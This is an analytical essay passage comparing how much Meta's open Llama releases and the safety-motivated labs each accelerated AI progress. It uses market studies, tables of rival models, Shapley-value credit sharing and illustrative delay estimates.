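Open models seem to take business from closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found that an open model costs 70 to 90 per cent less to use than an equally capable closed one. One of the studies also found that open models' share of an online marketplace changed with their price and ability relative to closed models. Customers treat the two as substitutes, as Taylor assumed.

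Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. Better chips and methods account for some of this drop, so it can't be used to measure competition from open models.

Whatever the cause, lower prices haven't stopped closed developers from investing, possibly because the market grew. In Taylor's formula, a larger market always increases spending on closed models, whereas a better free model either leaves it unchanged or ends it. In the square-root example, the best spending is (*nm*/2)², which is 25 when the market factor *nm* is 10. If the market doubles, the best spending rises to 100, and the company can stay in business until the free model has cost 25 instead of 6.25. ChatGPT raised *nm* by bringing in millions of new customers, while Llama raised *x*. ChatGPT's effect could easily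 have outweighed any discouragement from Llama.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

Björkegren looked for effects on US government bond yields from 47 AI models released between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. A bond's yield is the interest rate that buyers earn at its current price. Yields tend to rise when more people want to borrow, or when investors expect faster growth or higher inflation.

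For each type of release, he estimated how much the yield moved relative to its usual trend on each day from 15 trading days before the announcement to 15 after, then added up the daily movements. The long window allows for leaks beforehand and slow reactions afterwards, such as the fall in Nvidia's shares a week after DeepSeek released R1. Overlapping windows make the daily effects harder to separate, so he estimated both types of release together.

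The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The fall is statistically solid, but the rise is borderline, and in some of his other tests he couldn't distinguish it from the trend. The gap between the two, 27 to 30 basis points, was more robust. He found no consistent sign that the gap was due to the models' quality, their distance from the frontier or whether their makers were Chinese.

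One explanation Björkegren offers is that open models let more kinds of companies invest in AI, which raises demand for credit. If so, the study would be evidence that releases like Llama increase investment. But investors may instead have changed their expectations about growth, inflation or catastrophe, or other news may have coincided with the releases. The effects also look too large to take literally. If each open release raised yields by 13 basis points, 23 of them would have added about three percentage points, when the average yield was around 4.25 per cent. The closed releases would have cancelled this out, but it is hard to believe that AI announcements moved the bond market that much in either direction.

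Share prices are a more direct test, since free models should reduce the expected profits of companies that sell closed ones. In 2023 and 2024, shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. But the results were noisy, and over the full period the difference disappeared for the market as a whole and slightly reversed for Google and Amazon.

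### OpenAI's open-weight models

The free rival that changed OpenAI's policy in 2025 was DeepSeek, not Llama. Days after DeepSeek's R1 unsettled the markets, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed, VentureBeat reported. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman told CNBC that competition from Chinese open models was a major factor in the decision, according to TelecomLive's *Sam Altman admits China’s DeepSeek forced OpenAI’s hand on open models*.

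OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the company released the models to help organisations that couldn't afford or adapt closed models, and to have capable open models come from the United States. The larger model nearly matched o4-mini, which OpenAI was selling at the time, on core reasoning tests, and it ran on a single 80 GB chip. The smaller one performed about as well as o3-mini and needed only 16 GB of memory. OpenAI let anyone use both commercially.

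OpenAI was therefore giving away something close to a product it charged for. In Taylor's terms, it raised *x* itself while keeping its best models well above that level. A company loses little by doing this if Chinese developers are about to raise *x* anyway, and it may attract customers who later pay for something better. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI kept its most valuable intellectual property secret. The release is good evidence that free rivals affect what a leading lab gives away, but we can infer little from it about how fast the lab works on its next model.

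Meta's part in this was indirect at most, since DeepSeek had trained R1 on its own base model. A closed competitor provoked a more urgent response later that year. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025 because of the progress of Google's Gemini. Pichai had done the same at Google three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. In 2023 Sernau had wanted Google to see Llama as an equally serious threat, but Google went on building bigger models.

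## What would have happened without each actor

Other developers were releasing open models in the same years as Meta, so we can use the models that followed Llama to estimate how long people would have waited for a comparable one without it. We can't do the same for the safety-motivated labs, because Google, their most likely replacement, spent those years reacting to them. What Google would have done alone is partly guesswork.

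### Open models that could have replaced Llama

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Size (weights) | Drawback as a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Much weaker than Llama |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Weak for its size, and also Meta's |
| BLOOM | International research project | July 2022 | 176 billion | Weak for its size |
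| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi | May and September 2023 | 40 billion, then 180 billion | Small version poor, largest too big for most users |
| Qwen | Alibaba | August and November 2023 | 7 billion, then 72 billion | Adapted from Llama's design |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral, Paris | September 2023 | 7 billion | Two founders had helped to make Llama |
| DeepSeek LLM | DeepSeek | November 2023 | 67 billion | Design close to Llama's |

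The first three were available before Llama, but they were poor substitutes. Meta trained OPT on about one token of text per weight, and BLOOM's developers used about two. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, they should have used 20. OPT also would not have been available in a world without any of Meta's open releases.

Falcon would have been the best replacement for the first Llama. TII began training the 40-billion-weight version in December 2022, before Meta had announced Llama, so it can't have copied Meta's model. TII published the weights in late May 2023, about 12 weeks after Llama's weights leaked, and soon allowed free commercial use. People who wanted a model for a laptop would have waited longer. Falcon's 7-billion-weight version did little better than guessing on the exam questions in MMLU. Alibaba released a good model of that size in August, and Mistral released a better one at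 the end of September, nearly seven months after the leak.

Whether Mistral belongs in the list depends on whether "without Llama" means that Meta never trained the model or that it never released it. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix worked on Llama at Meta before they co-founded Mistral, and the third founder, Arthur Mensch, had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind. If Meta had never trained Llama, Lample and Lacroix would have had less experience and a weaker reputation with investors. But if Meta had trained Llama and kept it private, they might have left sooner to publish their own model.

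Llama 2 had a rival within two months. In September 2023, TII released Falcon-180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 A100 chips. The training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly four and a half times what Meta used for the largest Llama 2. TII's own assessment, in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), was that the model improved on Llama 2 and was, to its knowledge, one of the three best language models in the world. Few people could run it at home, however. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) says it needed at least 320 GB of memory, and argues that this defeats one of the main purposes of an open model. The largest Llama 2 takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Without Llama 2, users who needed a model of that size would have waited until November, when 01.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had strong models out.

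By the time Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its smaller models were no longer ahead. The scores below come from Epoch AI's index of general ability, where differences of less than a point mean very little.

| Meta's model | Score | Rival | Score | When the rival came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 118.4 | Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 119.4 | 4 weeks earlier |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 125.7 | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 125.5 | 6 weeks earlier |
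| Llama 3.1 405B | 128.1 | Mistral Large 2, November version | 128.5 | 4 months later |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 132.3 | 5 months later |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.5 | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 136.2 | 12 days earlier |

Meta had released slightly older versions of its two smaller models in April 2024, which gave it a lead of about two months over those rivals. Only the 405-billion-parameter model had no open equal for several months, and it was also the model the fewest people could run. Mistral published the first version of Mistral Large 2 the day after Meta released that model, so it must have decided to train its own before seeing Meta's. But Mistral required a separate licence for commercial use of the weights, so DeepSeek-V3 is the better replacement for companies.

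By one comparison, open models would probably have overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, only two months later without Meta. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four tests from 2022–2024 into a single score. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 only 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86, was the first open model in the comparison to overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo, nearly 17 months after OpenAI had opened its model to programmers. Without Meta, the first would probably have been Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which has about a sixth as many weights as Meta's largest model. On Epoch AI's index, though, both Qwen2-72B and Google's Gemma 2 27B were ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo by June 2024, before Llama 3.1 existed. The paper tested only a few models from each period, and in the two later periods it studied, all the open models that caught up were Chinese.

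| Release | Likely wait for a similar open model |
|---|---|
| Llama 1, March 2023 | 3 months for a large model, 5–7 for a small one |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 2–5 months |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | None for the smaller models, 4–5 months for the largest |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | None |

These waits may be too short, because Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek all learned from Llama and would have worked more slowly without it. They may also be too long, because Meta's releases left other companies less of the attention that comes from publishing the best open model. Without Llama, TII or Google might have published more, or sooner. The waits should not be added together, because somebody who waited three months for Falcon in 2023 would not have started 2024 three months behind. A fairly generous single estimate is that Llama brought forward the spread of capable models in 2023 and 2024 by six months.

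### Who else would have scaled up language models?

The smallest change to the labs' history would be removing only the launch of ChatGPT. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, and NDTV quotes Sundar Pichai telling the Dreamforce conference that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line". In April 2026 he told the podcast host John Collison that Google had chosen to hold its technology back. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) gives LaMDA's unreliability as the reason.

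Pichai has an obvious interest in making the gap look small. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but it did so under a "code red". He also said at Dreamforce that the product had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". With that worry and no rival on the market, Google could easily have waited another year.

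ChatGPT was built on GPT-3, and without GPT-3 the delay would have been longer. Other companies were already making language models bigger. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion weights in August 2019, Google one with 11 billion that October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020, so the record doubled in six months. At that pace, the field would have needed another 3.4 doublings, or 20 months, to reach GPT-3's 175 billion weights. It would have done so in October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

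This estimate extrapolates from two points, and it probably understates the delay. Nvidia's model was an enlarged GPT-2, so the trend already includes OpenAI's influence. Each doubling also costs more than the last, and somebody has to believe the money is well spent. On the other hand, Google had invented the transformer and had more chips than OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's people would also have been at Google, since Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei both worked there before joining OpenAI. They might have persuaded Google to try something similar, though Sutskever presumably left partly because he expected to do more elsewhere.

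The later history gives some idea of how often Google led when it had the chance. Cloutier and colleagues divide progress in language models since 2022 into three periods, associated with larger models, reasoning, and agents that do long tasks on a computer. OpenAI started the first two and Anthropic the third. Google started none, despite its resources. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of leading models is subjective, and OpenAI's model scored higher than Anthropic's on their own tests at the start of the third period. They note that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computation when answering. So reasoning models would probably have arrived within months of o1 even if OpenAI had not built it, but many of the other labs doing this research were competing because of OpenAI's earlier work.

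### Estimates of the labs' combined effect

Habryka's charge concerned all three labs together. People who discussed it with him in 2023 had very different estimates of the speed-up. One put it at around five years. Another had assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years and was surprised that anyone thought it was so little. Habryka gave about a 3 per cent chance that people close to the rationalist movement had brought AGI forward by more than a decade. A sceptic wasn't sure that the labs had given the field a ten-year head start, and argued that even if they had, a world without them would have reached AGI less than four years after ours.

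The sceptic argued, along similar lines to the overhang defence, that demand from video games and other industries would have kept making chips better and cheaper until somebody could afford to train a large model and convince investors. Progress would then have been quick.

Suppose that progress from the first serious attempt to some milestone takes *L* years in our world. Without the labs, it starts *s* years later but runs *r* times as fast. Then

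delay = *s* − *L*(1 − 1/*r*)

With a start five years late and a milestone that takes ten years in our world, the results are:

| How much faster the late starter moves, *r* | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Same pace | 5 years |
| 1.25 times | 3 years |
| 1.5 times | 20 months |
| 2 times | None |

So two people can agree that the labs started the race five years early and still disagree about whether that brought the finish forward. Someone who thinks progress depends mostly on chips will choose a high *r*, while someone who thinks it depends on a series of discoveries that each take time and must happen in order will choose one close to 1.

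In one fictional history of AI without the safety movement, progress starts more slowly but nearly catches up with ours by 2027. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody at the big companies talks about general intelligence. Cloud providers sell language models as dull but profitable office software, and the public doesn't notice until 2025. Hobbyists working with small free models are the first to find that much larger ones are better, but they can't pay for them, and the big companies quietly take up the idea. By 2027 those companies are training on far better chips than real companies had in 2024, with much less attention to safety.

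The story is useful because it shows what a late but fast start would require. Demand for large language models has funded much of the growth in AI chips, so a world that neglected these models until the mid-2020s would probably have had fewer chips to use. The story avoids this problem by having ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, license its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. Without an event like that, *r* falls and the delay grows. The story also has hobbyists using free weights to discover scaling, as OpenAI did in reality. If that could easily have happened, it strengthens the case that open models can contribute to progress at the frontier.

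Anyone who says that others would have done the same thing is assuming a lot about those others. A new competitor shows investors that a small company can keep up, and it gives established companies a reason to hurry. If we remove that company but leave everyone else's plans unchanged, we will underestimate its effect. The same goes for Llama, since Falcon and Qwen might have looked different without it. But Falcon-40B was trained before Llama came out, while we can't point to another company that was about to build GPT-3. It would be just as overconfident, though, to assume that nobody else would have built it for a decade.

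### Credit that both actors share

Several of the effects attributed to Llama also depended on the labs. Meta trained Llama with the help of DeepMind's research, and the makers of Alpaca and Vicuna fine-tuned it on answers from OpenAI's models. If we separately estimate how many months of progress would have been lost without Meta and how many without the labs, we count some of the same months twice.

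Suppose that Meta and OpenAI together brought forward cheap chatbots that anyone can run by 12 months. Without Llama, people could still have trained another base model, such as Falcon, on answers from OpenAI's models, and would have gained 8 months. With Llama but without those answers, they would have had to write all the training examples themselves, and would have gained 2. Removing Meta therefore reduces the gain by 4 months, and removing OpenAI reduces it by 10. These reductions add up to 14 months, which is more than the 12 months the two companies gained together.

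The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over the orders in which they could have joined.

| Order | Meta adds | OpenAI adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta first, then OpenAI | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| OpenAI first, then Meta | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Average | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Meta's share of the credit shrinks if other models could have replaced Llama. *Shapley values* considers a job that produces 100 units of good and that any one of several equally able applicants could fill. With one applicant, the employer and the applicant get 50 each. With three, the employer gets 75 and each applicant about 8. If OpenAI were the employer, and three equally good base models could learn from its answers, OpenAI would get 9 of the 12 months and Meta only 1. Meta's counterfactual effect would be zero. Meta was almost the only company offering such a model in early 2023, but many others did by the middle of 2024.

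The shares also depend on whom we count as one actor. In another example from the essay, a state government vaccinates people and a small charity sends them reminders. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as a single actor, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of which are needed. Similarly, suppose a 12-month gain required DeepMind's research on scaling, OpenAI's answers and Meta's weights. Each lab gets 4 months if the three are counted separately, but Meta gets 6 months for the same work if DeepMind and OpenAI count as one actor.

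This makes the Shapley value awkward for comparing one company with a group of three. It is still useful for catching estimates in which the months of speedup credited to each actor add up to more than the total speedup.

### An illustrative estimate for both

No study has measured how far either actor moved the frontier, but we can work out what someone would have to believe for each to come out ahead. For Llama, a simple formula is

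frontier gain = months of faster diffusion × share that feeds back

If Llama's releases gave people capable weights six months sooner, and one tenth of that speedup fed back to the frontier, the frontier would have moved ahead by an extra 0.6 months, or about 18 days. One tenth is a guess. The methods that frontier labs are known to have adopted from work on Llama wouldn't justify a higher figure, but the labs keep most of their methods secret.

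For the labs, the equivalent is

frontier gain = months of head start × share that lasts

Here the head start is how much earlier the labs reached something like GPT-3 than others would have. The share that lasts is the fraction of that head start remaining by the time of today's best models, after others have had time to catch up. The trend in model sizes suggested a head start of about 17 months, or roughly 18. If a quarter of it has lasted, the gain is four and a half months.

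| Assumptions | Llama | Safety-motivated labs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 months × 2% = 2 days | 6 months × 10% = 18 days |
| Middle | 6 months × 10% = 18 days | 18 months × 25% = 4.5 months |
| High | 12 months × 25% = 3 months | 5 years × 50% = 2.5 years |

All of these inputs are invented or very rough, and only the comparison between them is of much use. In each row, the labs' effect is seven to ten times Llama's. To reverse the middle row by changing a single figure, we would have to raise the share that feeds back, in Llama's case, from 10 per cent to more than 75, cut the labs' head start from 18 months to less than two and a half, or cut the share of that head start that lasts from 25 per cent to about 3.

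Llama is more likely to come out ahead if several assumptions change together. Someone who believes that Google would have matched OpenAI within six months, that 90 per cent of that lead has since disappeared, and that open research contributes a great deal to the frontier in ways nobody discloses would combine the high figure for Llama with the low one for the labs, and conclude that Meta moved the frontier about five times as far as the labs did. None of these beliefs is absurd, but each conflicts with some of the evidence. Google took almost four months to respond to ChatGPT even in an emergency, and open models have trailed closed ones on average since early 2023.

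The result also depends on removing all three labs at once. If Anthropic alone had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and done much of the same work there. Anthropic's effect on the frontier up to 2023 could well have been smaller than Llama's, though that is less plausible for the years since.

Meta may not have done more than the labs to spread capable models. The estimate that Llama sped up their spread by six months assumes that OpenAI had already shown that large models work and DeepMind had already published how to train them efficiently. If both results had come 18 months later, Falcon, Qwen and Llama itself would probably have been delayed too. If open models had been delayed by more than six months, the labs would have done more than Meta to spread capable models, even though they kept most of their own weights private.

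### Why a delay is not an absence

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. That percentage seems usable in place of one of the guesses above. If only that much of the labs' 18-month head start had lasted, they would have moved the frontier by 26 to 39 days, not much more than the 18 days in the middle estimate for Llama.

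But delaying one training run removes very little of what a company does. When the run starts in January, Anthropic will still have its researchers, its chips and everything it has learned, and it may well have found better methods during the wait. Its competitors also know that the delay is temporary.

The delay grows quickly when a restriction affects research itself and applies repeatedly. Gould and Bostock found that if companies had to wait 60 days before using each new model for AI research, superintelligence would arrive 126 days later, about twice the length of a single wait. Lifland estimated, with wide uncertainty, that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Companies would still have their previous models during these waits.

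If OpenAI had never existed, there would have been no earlier model to fall back on and no GPT-3 paper for others to learn from. Google would have had no ChatGPT to respond to, and investors would have had no example of a start-up that beat Google. OpenAI's researchers would have worked elsewhere and other companies would have bought the chips, which would have made up some of the loss. A six-week delay at Anthropic would not be offset in these ways, because its staff would have no need to look for other jobs and it would keep its chips.
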